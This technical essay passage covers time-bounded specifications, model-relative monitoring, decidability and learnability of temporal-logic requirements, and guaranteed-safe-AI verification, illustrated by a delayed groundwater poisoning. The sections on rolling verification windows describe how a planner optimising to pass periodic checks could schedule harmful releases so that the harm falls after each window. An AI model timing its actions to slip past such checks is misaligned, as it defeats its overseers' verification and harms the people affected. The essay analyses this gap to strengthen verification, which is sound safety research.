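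The three rules about the coolant don't provide such a point. After a cleanup in year 3, the verdict on G¬c is still "unknown", because the planner could order another release in year 40 that nobody cleans up. Adding a rule that the factory made only one batch of the additive makes the record through the cleanup a model-relative good prefix, so the monitor can report "true" in year 3.

On the simulated conveyor belt, by contrast, the verdict on "no fault ever" can never be "true", since a fault can begin at any time. A real aquifer is probably more like the belt, because someone can always bring in a new chemical.

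A model can also rule out harm if it includes a predictable planner. Suppose the planner's program always has workers clean up a release after three years, and they always do. Then no release stays in the ground for more than three years, so the engineers can prove G¬c by invariance before the first release, however many batches there are. The empty record is then already a good prefix, with the proof as its certificate.

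### Models that allow too much or too little

Let R be the set of traces that can really happen, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose first that the model over-approximates R, so that M contains all of R and perhaps more. If an observed record α is a bad prefix relative to M, every trace in M that begins with α violates P. Every real trace that begins with α is in M, so it violates P as well. The same argument works for good prefixes. A verdict of "true" or "false" based on such a model is therefore never wrong. This is why Leucker used over-approximations, and why Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to over-approximate future effects where that is feasible.

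The drawback of enlarging M is that engineers get fewer verdicts. Every record that is bad relative to the larger model and fits the smaller one is also bad relative to the smaller one. But a record that is bad relative to the smaller model stops being bad if the larger model adds even one harmless continuation of it. For example, chemists may be unable to rule out that soil bacteria digest the additive before it does any damage. The record through year 5 then has an allowed continuation without a poisoning, so engineers cannot give the "false" verdict until year 9, when the breakdown product shows that the bacteria have not done so.

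It takes even less for a model to have no good prefixes. If the model allows the old landfill to leak and poison people in any year, no record is a good prefix for G¬c, so a verifier using that model has to reject every plan.

Allowing for rival theories has the same effect. Suppose two groups of chemists disagree, and the engineers allow every trace that either group's model allows. As long as the record fits both models, the monitor can reach a verdict only if both models imply the same one. Henzinger and Saraç give an example of two assumptions that each make a property monitorable, meaning a verdict always remains possible. The property isn't monitorable under the union of the two assumptions, because some records lead to "true" under one and "false" under the other, and no further observation shows which assumption is correct.

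Suppose the model leaves out a trace t that can really happen. The definition of a model-relative good prefix concerns only traces in M, so it places no condition on t. If t begins with a good prefix and later contains a poisoning, the monitor reports "true" before the poisoning happens.

For example, part of the additive might evaporate and reach a reservoir with the rain, where cleaning up the ground doesn't help. The chemists overlook this path. There is only one batch, workers clean up in year 3, and the monitor reports "true". Nothing contradicts the model for the next 19 years. Then, in year 23, people who drink from the reservoir fall ill, and the verdict changes to "out of model". Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues proved that a "true" or "false" verdict can only change to "out of model". The change comes too late to help here, because the first observation that contradicts the model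 is the harm itself.

Some gaps between a world model M and the world never show up in a finite record. If M is a safety property, every trace outside M has a finite beginning that no trace in M shares, so a monitor that sees every state will eventually report "out of model" if the actual trace is outside M. But M may contain a liveness assumption, such as "workers eventually clean up every release". Even if some release is never cleaned up, no finite record contradicts that assumption.

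A missing trace can also cause a false alarm. If bacteria do digest the additive but the model leaves them out, the monitor reports "false" in year 5 even though nobody will ever be poisoned. This may lead to an expensive, unnecessary waterworks, which is a much smaller mistake than false assurance.

If M contains extra traces that can't really happen, its verdicts are still correct, but its claims about what the planner can achieve may be wrong. Suppose the model includes a cleanup service that the county doesn't have. Each "true" or "false" is correct because M still contains every real trace, but the calculated losing region is too small. The planner appears to have until year 5 to order a cleanup, when the poisoning has been inevitable since the release. A cautious model should therefore give the surroundings every move they might have, and the planner only the moves it certainly has.

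### Trusting the model for 23 years

None of this changes what G¬c forbids. G¬c also remains a safety property under any model because, as Henzinger and Saraç note, a property that is safety under one assumption is safety under every stronger one. A model can do more for requirements that are not safety properties. Without a model, no finite record can refute G(c → F r), "engineers eventually restore the supply after every poisoning". But suppose that, in the model, if a second poisoning comes before the supply is restored, people abandon the town and nobody ever restores the supply. A finite record with two poisonings and no restoration between them is then a model-relative bad prefix.

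Adding assumptions can be taken too far. Henzinger and Saraç prove that every property becomes a safety property under some assumption, and the assumption they use is the liveness part of the property in Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. For G(c → F r), the liveness part is the requirement itself, so engineers who made the requirement checkable this way would be assuming that the promised repair will happen.

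With the model, inspectors can get a "false" verdict for G¬c in year 5 instead of year 23, but they have to rely on a prediction about the next 18 years instead of medical records. The samples in year 9 test part of this prediction. If they are clean, the monitor reports "out of model" and the inspectors have to reconsider the alarm. If they contain the breakdown product, the chemists were right about the first nine years, but a rival model in which the product decays into a harmless salt before it reaches the wells also predicts this result. A certificate issued before the release lacks even this support, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the model for the whole latency, during which small errors in the model can add up.

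## What is gained when "never" becomes "not within T years"?

No record can ever confirm G¬c, "mass poisoning never happens", but a record can confirm a version with an end date. If nobody has been poisoned by the end of year 30, inspectors can confirm "no mass poisoning from year 0 through year 30" and stop checking. However, a poisoning in year 31 would not violate this version. The end date also makes computation easier, though less than one might expect for a requirement as simple as G¬c, and it helps a great deal if an AI system has to learn from experience how to meet the requirement.

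### Temporal logic with time limits

*Metric temporal logic*, which Koymans introduced in 1990, puts an interval of time on each temporal operator. With time in years:

- **G[0,30] p**: p holds at all times from now until 30 years from now.
- **F[0,10] q**: q holds at some time in the next 10 years.
- **p U[0,10] q**: q holds at some time in the next 10 years, and p holds until then.

An operator without an interval has no time limit, as before. An interval can also start later, as in F[3,4] q, or consist of a single instant, as in F[10,10] q, which means "q holds exactly ten years from now". Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the Decidability and Complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Words*, give the example of a process that must acquire a lock within two seconds of requesting it and release it exactly one second later. Ordinary temporal logic can specify the order of these events but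 not their timing.

*Signal temporal logic*, which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, applies the same operators to quantities that vary over time. If x is the concentration of the breakdown product in micrograms per litre, G[0,30](x < 10) requires x to stay below 10 for 30 years. A monitor can then report a margin as well as a verdict. If x peaks at 7, the margin is 3 micrograms per litre. A record made of letters would show only that the water met the limit.

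When each step is a year, the intervals are only shorthand. If X means "in the next state", G[0,2]¬c is the same as ¬c ∧ X¬c ∧ XX¬c. The 30-year version has 31 such terms, and with daily records it would have about 11,000.

If every temporal operator in a formula has a finite interval, the longest possible wait for a verdict can be calculated from the formula. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, calls this the *horizon* and computes it from the innermost parts of the formula outward. A letter has horizon 0, "not" leaves the horizon unchanged, "and" and "or" take the larger of the two horizons, and G[a,b] or F[a,b] adds b. So G[0,30]¬c has a horizon of 30 years. G[0,30](c → F[0,10] r) has a horizon of 40, because engineers have until year 40 to repair the damage from a poisoning in year 30.

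A finite horizon also makes it possible to count failures. One of Lanotte's examples is a hospital rule that staff must document an intervention within a fixed time after a low-oxygen alert. Once that time has passed, each alert is either a success or a failure, so the hospital can compute a success rate. Without a time limit, no alert would ever count as a failure, because the intervention could still come. The same method would work for many coolant releases with a 30-year window, but no release could count as harmless until 30 years after it happened.

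### Windows and deadlines

A time limit can be a *window*, which limits when the requirement applies, or a *deadline*, which limits how long people may take to respond to an event. The promise of repair can include both.

| Requirement | Formula | Can a record refute it? | Can a record confirm it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers eventually restore the supply after every poisoning | G(c → F r) | No | No | Liveness |
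| They do so within ten years, after every poisoning | G(c → F[0,10] r) | Yes | No | Safety |
| They eventually do so, after every poisoning through year 30 | G[0,30](c → F r) | No | Yes | Guarantee (and liveness) |
| They do so within ten years, after every poisoning through year 30 | G[0,30](c → F[0,10] r) | Yes | Yes | Finitary |

Adding a deadline to a requirement creates bad prefixes, and adding a window creates good ones. If nobody restores the supply on the coolant trace, inspectors can use the record at the end of year 33 to refute both requirements that have a deadline. The other two stay open, since engineers might still restore the supply. If engineers instead restore it in year 30, inspectors can confirm at the end of that year that both requirements with a window are met. The requirement with only a deadline stays open forever, because there could be another poisoning in year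 500 that nobody repairs in time.

G¬c doesn't require anything to happen eventually, so there is nothing to put a deadline on. It already has bad prefixes, and restricting it to a window gives it good ones too, provided the window starts at a fixed date. An authority might instead demand every year that there be no mass poisoning in the *next* 30 years, which is G G[0,30]¬c. This is equivalent to G¬c, though it sounds weaker, because every future year lies inside one of the windows.

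A window also makes it possible to refute "no new catastrophe", the rule that compares the actual history with a baseline. It becomes

F[0,30] c₁ → F[0,30] c₂

and two records through year 30, one of the actual history (c₁) and one of the baseline (c₂), always settle it. The loophole with the unreliable landfill also nearly closes, because the probability that the landfill poisons people in the baseline, and so excuses the planner, falls from 1 to about 3%.

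Deadlines can be evaded in another way, by extending them. In year 32, with no repair expected soon, the operator might persuade the authority to allow twenty years instead of ten. Lanotte studies monitors whose rules an AI component may propose to revise, and addresses this problem by keeping every obligation under the version of the rule in force when it arose. The engineers would still have to repair the damage of year 23 by year 33, and only poisonings after the change would get the longer deadline.

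### Why a deadline needs time to keep passing

If a model has one state per year, ten steps after a poisoning is ten years later. Many formal models instead give events real-valued timestamps, and in those models a deadline does not guarantee a bad prefix.

Suppose people fall ill at the start of year 23, and a laboratory then tests the water at times 28, 30.5, 31.75 and so on, each time halving the time left until year 33. This infinite sequence of tests never reaches year 33. If the supply is never restored during the sequence, the trace violates G(c → F[0,10] r). But it has no bad prefix, because after every test engineers still have time to restore the supply. On this trace, a finite series of tests therefore cannot refute the requirement, just as it could not if there were no deadline.

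Computer scientists call such traces *Zeno* traces, after Zeno's paradox in which Achilles must cover infinitely many shrinking distances to catch a tortoise. No real laboratory can run infinitely many tests in ten years, so they usually allow only traces on which time *diverges*, where the timestamps eventually exceed every bound. Every trace then has an event after the deadline of year 33. If nobody has restored the supply by the deadline, the record up to that event is a bad prefix.

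In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) used this observation to explain why the standard division into safety and liveness fits timed requirements badly. Requiring a response eventually is a classic liveness property, but requiring it within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. This difference depends on time moving on by itself, so Henzinger defined safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time.

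Ouaknine and Worrell apply this to a whole class of formulas, which they call Safety MTL. A formula belongs to the class if, once it is rewritten so that "not" applies only to single letters, every "until" has a bounded interval. This includes every "eventually", which is a special case of "until", but "always" may be unbounded. So G(c → F[0,10] r) belongs to the class, but F r doesn't. Every formula in the class is a safety property relative to the divergence of time. The proof uses an automaton that turns each bounded "until" into a timeout. If the ten years pass without r, the automaton has no permitted move at the next event, so a violation always shows up after finitely many events.

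The claim that time diverges is itself a liveness assumption, since no finite record could refute it. But it requires only that the clock doesn't stall, which nobody would dispute for a real aquifer, whereas the assumption in Henzinger and Saraç's theorem could be the promise in question.

In a *model* of an aquifer, unlike a real one, time can stop. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, represent time by an ordinary variable called "now" and warn that one can then accidentally write programs in which time stops, or keeps advancing but never passes some limit. Suppose a world model expresses the repair deadline as a rule that the clock cannot pass year 33 until someone restores the supply, and another rule makes restoration impossible. After the poisoning, the model's clock stops at year 33. No trace in the model misses the deadline, so a careless verifier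 would accept the plan. A model whose clock stops in year 22 would pass "no mass poisoning through year 30" in the same way. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the model is machine closed with respect to the passage of time, which means that every finite history it allows can be extended to one in which time advances without bound.

Researchers disagreed about whether time needs special treatment. Abadi and Lamport argued that the existing methods needed no fundamental change. Henzinger (1991), in *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, had denied that time is just another parameter of the state, because it is continuous, never runs backwards and grows without bound, and program variables generally have none of these properties. Both sides warned about Zeno behaviour, in which infinitely many steps happen in a finite time. One simple precaution is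 to give every step a minimum duration, as the yearly records do, though Abadi and Lamport note that this can make some systems harder to describe.

With timestamps, the date settles a requirement such as "no mass poisoning within 30 years", rather than any fixed number of events. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) notes that if time diverges, a window contains only finitely many events. But there is no limit on how many, so a thousand water tests, or a million, may all take place before year 30.

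### When the history itself ends

So far the window has limited only the requirement, and the history has continued after it. We can also end the history at year 30, so that a trace consists of only the 31 states from year 0 through year 30. A complete record then has no continuation, so it is a bad prefix if it violates the requirement and a good prefix if it satisfies it. Every requirement on such histories is therefore finitary, and is a safety property. The only liveness property left is the one that allows every history, because a complete record that violates a requirement cannot be extended into one that satisfies it.

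Ending histories at year 30 changes what formulas mean, even when their wording stays the same. In the last year of a history, "always" and "eventually" both refer to that year alone, so F G¬c, "poisoning eventually stops", becomes "there is no poisoning in year 30". A trace with a mass poisoning in every year from 0 to 29 and none in year 30 satisfies it. The repair requirement, G(c → F r), gains an unintended deadline at the end of year 30. Engineers have 28 years to repair a poisoning in year 2 and seven years to repair one in year 23, but they must repair a poisoning in year 30 that same year. A specification that needs a repair deadline should state it in the formula.

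The collapse depends on a fixed last year. If histories are finite but can have any length, F r has no bad prefix, because any record without a restoration can be extended to a longer history that contains one.

### What a computer can decide

Some questions about timed requirements are *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer every instance correctly. The two questions that matter most in practice are *satisfiability* (whether any trace satisfies a formula) and *model checking* (whether every trace of a given system does). The systems here are *timed automata*, finite machines with clocks that they can reset and compare with whole numbers.

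The answers depend on which instants the temporal operators range over. In the *continuous* semantics, the system has a state at every instant and the operators range over all instants. In the *pointwise* semantics, they range only over the instants at which an event occurs. *Time-Bounded Verification* (Ouaknine, Rabinovich and Worrell, 2009) uses the continuous semantics, while Ouaknine and Worrell used the pointwise one.

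| Time | Semantics | Satisfiability and model checking for metric temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number steps, unlimited | One state or event per step | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Real numbers, unlimited | Continuous | Undecidable |
| Real numbers from 0 up to N | Continuous | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Real numbers, finite records of any duration | Pointwise | Decidable, but not primitive recursive |

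"EXPSPACE-complete" is the counterpart of "PSPACE-complete" for memory that can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The input includes the bound N in binary, so extending the window from 30 years to 60 lengthens the input by only one digit. The complexity in the last row is far higher, growing faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)).

Satisfiability is undecidable because formulas can require exact delays. G(p → F[1,1] q), for example, requires a q exactly one time unit after every p. Between any two instants there are infinitely many others, so a single time unit can hold a pattern of events representing the whole memory of a computer, however large. Formulas can then use exact delays to copy the pattern into the next unit, with the changes that one program step would make. For any program, a formula can therefore describe a complete run, and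 it is satisfiable exactly when the program halts. No method can decide in general whether programs halt, so none can decide whether such formulas are satisfiable. This construction fails in a window of N units because arbitrarily long runs do not fit.

In the pointwise semantics the copying is unreliable. The formula ensures that every p has its q one unit later, but additional q's can appear with no p one unit before them, because nobody observes the system at that instant. Ouaknine and Worrell used this to show that the problem is decidable for finite records, contrary to several published claims. They also showed that model checking for Safety MTL is decidable on infinite pointwise records, and later proved in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that satisfiability is decidable too. A repair deadline in the pointwise semantics is therefore decidable without a window.

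Checking G¬c, "no mass poisoning ever", against a timed automaton only requires finding out whether the automaton can ever reach a poisoning. Ouaknine and colleagues recall that this reachability problem has long been known to be decidable using only polynomial memory, even with unlimited time. If the records are yearly, the table's first row applies and every requirement in metric temporal logic is decidable. So undecidability is a poor reason to cut "ever" down to 30 years. A time bound does help with requirements that combine exact delays with continuous time, such as a rule that valves must close exactly one second after an alarm.

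A time limit can also make more properties expressible. When time is unbounded and poisonings can happen at any instant, metric temporal logic cannot express "at some time there are three poisonings within a single year". Ouaknine and colleagues proved that over a bounded stretch of time, metric temporal logic can express everything that first-order logic can express about the order of instants and steps of one time unit. This includes the three poisonings, though the formula may depend on the length of the stretch.

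A time bound also helps with requirements that compare several histories. In *Deciding branching hyperproperties for real time systems*, Deka, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended metric temporal logic so that a formula can refer to several executions at once, including one that branches off from another partway through. A baseline is such a branch, because it agrees with the actual history until the planner acts. The researchers proved that checking a timed automaton against these formulas is undecidable in general, in both semantics. It becomes decidable in both when only executions up to a fixed time are considered, even with no limit on the number of events before then. Their proof translates the question into a logic that Ouaknine and colleagues had shown to be decidable on bounded time, but the running time of this method exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. The exact complexity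 of the time-bounded problem is still open.

### Learning from a limited number of trials

The discussion so far has assumed that someone supplies a model of the environment. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI agent starts without one and has to learn how its environment works by trying actions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which temporal-logic requirements this can work reliably for.

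Yang and colleagues model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the probability that the resulting trace satisfies the requirement. A requirement is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, in every environment, finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. They proved that a formula of ordinary temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

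The proof that other formulas fail uses two environments that look alike. In a groundwater version, the planner must use one of two additives, A or B, each year.

- **In World 1**, A has a probability p each year of sealing the rock, which protects the water for ever. B has the same probability each year of causing a mass poisoning that nobody can undo.
- **In World 2**, A and B have swapped effects.

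In all other cases nothing happens that year and the planner chooses again. The requirement is G¬c. The argument then has four steps:

1. In World 1 the best policy is always to use A, which satisfies G¬c with probability 1. In World 2 the same policy sooner or later poisons people with probability 1, so its value there is 0.
2. For every policy, the values in the two worlds add up to 1. With probability 1 there is eventually a year in which something happens, and whichever additive the planner uses in that year is the right one in exactly one of the worlds. If ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
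3. As long as the samples contain neither a sealing nor a poisoning, they are equally likely in both worlds. Given such samples, the learner's chance of picking a near-optimal policy is at most one half in at least one of the worlds.
4. The probability that N samples contain a sealing or a poisoning is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 samples, the last expression is 9.5%. In at least one of the worlds, then, the learner succeeds with a probability of at most about 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. Yang and colleagues turn the argument into a lower bound on the number of samples:

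N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a success rate of 90% (δ = 0.1) and p = 0.0001, this gives about 16,100 samples, or 1.6 million if p is a hundred times smaller. The learner doesn't know p, so it can never tell whether it has enough samples. Unlimited testing wouldn't help either, because the theorem also covers learners that may test any action in any state as often as they like.

The general proof relies on traces that stay undecided forever. For G¬c, a trace on which nothing ever happens satisfies the requirement, but a poisoning could still violate it after any number of quiet years. For F r, the same trace violates the requirement, but a restoration could still satisfy it after any number of years. Yang and colleagues showed that every temporal-logic formula that is not a guarantee property has a trace of the first kind, and every formula that is not a safety property has one of the second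 kind. Finitary formulas are exactly those that are both, so every other formula has at least one such trace. The proof uses this trace to build two worlds that stay on it with probability 1 − p at each decision.

Even with its deadline, G(c → F[0,10] r) isn't PAC-learnable, because it has bad prefixes but no good ones and so isn't finitary.

A window helps because a transition that is too rare to show up in the samples is also too rare to matter much before the window ends. If the requirement in the two worlds is "no mass poisoning through year 30" and p is 0.0001, even a planner that always uses the wrong additive has only a 0.3% chance of poisoning people within the window. Every policy is then within 0.3 percentage points of the best, so a learner with a tolerance of one percentage point can choose without any samples. The choice matters at that tolerance only if p is above about 0.00034.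 In that case, about 6,900 samples give a 90% chance of seeing a sealing or a poisoning, and a single such event shows which world it is. The learner can calculate this number in advance, without knowing p. The drawback for the town is that the wrong additive remains dangerous after year 30.

Yang and colleagues convert any finitary formula into a reward that the agent collects within a fixed number of steps. Efficient algorithms for learning from such rewards already existed. They also ran several published algorithms for learning temporal-logic requirements on small environments, including the pair above with "eventually reach the good state" as the goal. For each value of p they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.001, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 with more samples, but the algorithms needed more samples to reach 90% when p was smaller.

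*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the positive half of the theorem to requirements that give each trace a score. Such a requirement is PAC-learnable if its score is *uniformly continuous*, which means that for every tolerance there is a number of steps H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance. A score of 0 or 1 meets this condition only if some fixed number of first steps always determines it, so for yes-or-no requirements "uniformly continuous" means the same as "finitary". The condition also covers rewards that count for less the later they come. It is not necessary for PAC-learnability. The paper's version of PAC-learnability also drops the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial.

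### Assumptions that make "never" learnable

The negative result holds for a learner that must cope with every possible environment. Yang and colleagues list earlier work that obtained guarantees for requirements without a time limit by assuming more. Brázdil and colleagues assumed that the learner knows the smallest transition probability in the environment. If chemists could guarantee that every possible effect of an additive has a probability of at least 0.0001 per year, about 23,000 samples would distinguish the two worlds with a probability of 90%. Fu and Topcu's guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, so the learner has to know that time in advance.

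Ashok and colleagues weakened the guarantee instead. Their algorithm returns the best policy it can find in the available time, with a bound on how far that policy may be from optimal. The bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

For delayed harm, a known minimum probability is a strong assumption. A thousand uneventful samples can't support it, since they would be quite likely even if a reaction had a yearly probability of 0.0001. The minimum has to come from chemical theory, so the learner still relies on a world model.

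The theorem is about finding a good policy by trial and error, and it doesn't limit what a verifier can prove about a given policy in a given model. If the engineers know they are in World 1, they can prove by invariance, without any samples, that a planner that always uses A satisfies G¬c. Dalrymple and colleagues have this situation in mind when they call for proofs relative to a world model. But if the engineers have to infer the model from data, the same arithmetic applies to them, and they usually can't determine from 1,000 samples whether their proof is about the right world.

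The two worlds are also a worst case, because the planner has to use one of the additives every year. If it could use neither, and the chemists already knew that plain water harms nobody, the planner could satisfy G¬c without learning anything.

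## What is lost when the requirement stops at T?

A requirement that stops at year T accepts some histories that G¬c, "mass poisoning never happens", rejects. They are the traces that satisfy

G[0,T]¬c ∧ F c

or "no mass poisoning through year T, but one at some later time". A longer window makes this set smaller but never empties it. For any single trace with a poisoning, some window is long enough (23 years for the coolant trace). But no window is long enough for all of them, because for every T there is a trace whose first poisoning comes in year T + 1. On that trace there could also be a poisoning in every later year, and the requirement would still hold.

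### How many harms a window misses

How much is lost in practice depends on the latency. Suppose every release eventually causes a poisoning, and the latency is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years. The share of poisonings that come more than T years after the release is then e^(−T/30). For a 10-year window, this is 72%.

That figure assumes the window opens at the release. If the window has fixed dates, a release in year 8 of a 10-year window is observed for only two years. If releases are spread evenly over the window, the missed share rises to (30/T)(1 − e^(−T/30)).

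| Window | Missed if the release is in year 0 | Missed if releases are spread over the window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72% | 85% |
| 30 years | 37% | 63% |
| 60 years | 14% | 43% |
| 90 years | 5% | 32% |

Starting a new window at every release, with G(a → G[0,T]¬c), reduces the losses to those in the middle column. But the planner could always order another release, so no record can confirm this formula, and the inspectors would lose the final verdict that was the main reason for having a window.

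The loss depends on how latencies are distributed, not only on their mean. If the latency is always exactly 30 years, a 10-year window misses every poisoning and a 30-year window misses none. Past experience can also mislead, because the long latencies haven't had time to show up. Suppose the true mean is 30 years and chemists look back at releases from ten years ago. They will have seen only the 28% of poisonings that came within ten years, with an average latency of 4.7 years, so a 10-year window would look generous to them.

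### Rolling the window forward

An obvious reply is to renew the window before it runs out. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this reply to defend the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues against Andrew Dickson's criticism that guarantees may be obtainable only over short periods. It quotes the original paper's suggestion to deploy an AI system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

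As a formula, the rolling window loses nothing, since "always no mass poisoning in the next ten years" is equivalent to G¬c. As a procedure, it can lose everything. Suppose that a verifier with a perfect world model asks every year whether the planner's current plan leads to a poisoning within ten years:

- In year 0 the check covers years 0 to 10, so the release passes.
- In year 12 it covers years 12 to 22, and the plan passes for the thirteenth time.
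- In year 13 it covers years 13 to 23 and fails for the first time, eight years after the last year in which a cleanup works.

All thirteen certificates were correct. The formula is false in year 0 because one of the later checks will fail, but the procedure evaluates only one check at a time. To know in year 0 that every later check will pass, the verifier would have to prove G¬c.

The window T that the procedure needs depends on the latency L and on d, the number of years after the release in which a cleanup still works. A yearly check first fails in year L − T, or in year 0 if T is at least L. The check stops the release only if T is at least L, which is 23 years here. It catches the problem in time for a cleanup only if L − T is at most d, so T must be at least L − d, or 18 years.

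| Window | First failed check | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Year 13 | Nothing that removes the additive |
| 17 years | Year 6 | Nothing, by one year |
| 18 years | Year 5 | Clean up, if workers start that year |
| 20 years | Year 3 | Clean up, with two years to spare |
| 23 years | Year 0 | Cancel the release |

If organising a cleanup takes two years, the window grows from 18 years to 20. If the latency is uncertain, L has to be the longest latency the model allows, not the average.

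These figures also depend on a check every year. If a new check comes only when the old window expires, even a 30-year window is too short. With checks in years 0 and 30, a release planned for year 10 passes the first check because the poisoning comes in year 33, after the window ends. By the second check, cleanup has been useless for 15 years. Any release from year 8 through year 24 also passes the first check and can no longer be usefully cleaned up by the second, so a planner that optimises for passing checks would have a reason to choose those years.

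### Checking for a way back

The rolling window fails because, after the release, passing one check does not guarantee that the planner can pass the next. From year 6 on, the plan still passes every check until year 12, but nothing the planner does can make it pass in year 13.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes a design that addresses this, the *black-box simplex architecture*. An advanced controller does the useful work, and a simpler baseline controller can take over. The verifier checks whether the baseline controller will still be able to recover, not whether the advanced controller will cause harm in the next few steps. If the next two steps would take the system out of the region from which the baseline controller can recover, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

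In the coolant example, a two-year look-ahead can succeed even though a ten-year one failed. Suppose the baseline controller is a program that immediately orders a cleanup, and the town is recoverable through year 5. In year 4, the verifier checks two years ahead, finds that year 6 is outside the recoverable region, and hands control to the baseline program, which orders the cleanup in year 5.

Someone must still analyse the long horizon beforehand, to show that a cleanup within five years prevents the poisoning for good and that a later one doesn't. Control engineers do this with a terminal invariant set, a set of states that the baseline controller can keep the system in for ever. They need to prove this only once, rather than for every plan. But if they define "recoverable" as "no poisoning in the next ten years", then year 12 counts as recoverable and the design fails in the same way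 as the rolling window.

The post concludes that guaranteed safe AI would not be much less useful if it were limited to short horizons. That seems right for an aircraft, where engineers know which situations a backup controller can handle. For a new chemical, however, finding the recoverable region requires the same knowledge of the latency as a 23-year check. The post describes the horizons over which anyone can verify a policy to be safe or recoverable as an open question.

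### A goal with an end date and a prohibition with an end date

Time limits have also been suggested as a remedy for *lock-in*. An AI system that must avoid harm might keep the world on whichever path looks least harmful, and so prevent changes that people would want. In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one of its advocates suggested time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe against this. A critic asked whether they would also remove any guarantee about outcomes after the time limit.

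The answer depends on what the limit applies to. A *utility function* gives each history a score, which the AI system tries to maximize. A time-bounded one scores only what happens up to T. Suppose the planner earns up to one point a year for cheap cooling over five years and loses ten points if it is still running afterwards. It can earn at most five points, so staying on to earn more is never worth the ten-point loss. It also has no reason to take control of the town's wells for the next century, because nothing else after year 5 affects its score.

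For the same reason, the planner has no incentive to avoid a poisoning in year 23. If the additive saves a little money in year 0, the planner will prefer to release it. If the owner of the landfill offers cheaper cooling now in return for control of the wells later, the five-year score counts only the cheaper cooling. The time limit removes the planner's own long-term goals, but its actions can still have long-term effects.

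The specification determines which plans the verifier accepts, and a separate utility function ranks the accepted plans. Engineers can therefore give the planner a five-year objective and still require a proof of G¬c, or of "no mass poisoning through year 100". The critic's worry is justified if the specification also stops at year five. If only the objective stops then, the guarantee is unchanged, and it matters more because the objective no longer covers year 23.

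However, an unlimited G¬c can bring lock-in back, because the only plans that satisfy it may be those in which the planner keeps the landfill sealed forever. Putting an end date on the planner's objective doesn't help with this. The narrower rule "no mass poisoning before someone else breaks an assumption" does help, without allowing harm just because it comes late.

### When a finite window loses nothing

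Stopping the requirement at T loses nothing if the world model rules out every trace on which the first poisoning comes after T. For example, if the planner can release the factory's single batch only in year 0, and the latency is at most 23 years, then G[0,23]¬c and G¬c accept exactly the same traces of the model. A known latency isn't enough without a last date for releases, since the planner might order a release in year 400.

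In verification, a short check is sometimes enough even though violations can come arbitrarily late. *Bounded model checking*, which Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, searches a model for violations that occur within k steps. In general, finding none proves nothing about step k + 1. According to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024), such guarantees don't straightforwardly extend to the entire system. But some values of k, called *completeness thresholds*, are large enough that finding no violation within k steps proves that there is none at all.

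For requirements like G¬c, the model's *diameter* is a completeness threshold. The diameter is the greatest distance from any position in the model to another that can be reached from it, where distance is the length of the shortest route. If a poisoning is reachable from the start, the shortest route to it is no longer than the diameter, so a search to that depth will find it.

In one simple model, the planner has a single batch and may release it at any time. The positions are "unreleased", "0 years since release" to "23 years since release", when the poisoning happens, "afterwards", and "cleaned up", which workers can reach through year 5. Of the shortest routes between positions, the longest goes from "unreleased" to "afterwards" and takes 25 steps. Checking all traces for 25 years is therefore as good as checking them forever. The search doesn't reach the trace with a release in year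 400 and a poisoning in year 423, but it finds one with a release in year 1 and a poisoning in year 24.

A completeness threshold works only for the whole set of traces. On the single trace with the release in year 400, "no mass poisoning through year 25" is true and G¬c is false. A verifier can therefore use the threshold to stop checking before the release, but inspectors can't use it to decide when to stop watching the aquifer.

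The planner also has to be part of the model. Suppose its program counts the years and orders its only release in year 400. The count is then part of each position, and the shortest route to the poisoning has 423 steps. A threshold calculated from the chemistry alone would be far too small.

### How large the threshold can be

Some systems have very small diameters. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters from 1 to 8 for synchronous distributed algorithms in the literature. Its method uses a solver to test one number after another until it finds the diameter, and it may never stop if the system has no bound.

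A promise such as F r, "engineers eventually restore the supply", needs a different threshold. A finite model violates F r if it allows an endless route without a restoration. The threshold is the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest route that never visits a position twice. Any longer route without r contains a loop, which the system could repeat for ever without a restoration.

The recurrence diameter can be very large even when the diameter is small. In a model with 20 yes-or-no facts, where any combination of facts can follow any other, the diameter is 1, but the longest loop-free route visits all 2²⁰ combinations and has 1,048,575 steps. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) cites a theorem by Biere and colleagues that the recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter and can be exponentially larger in the number of such facts.

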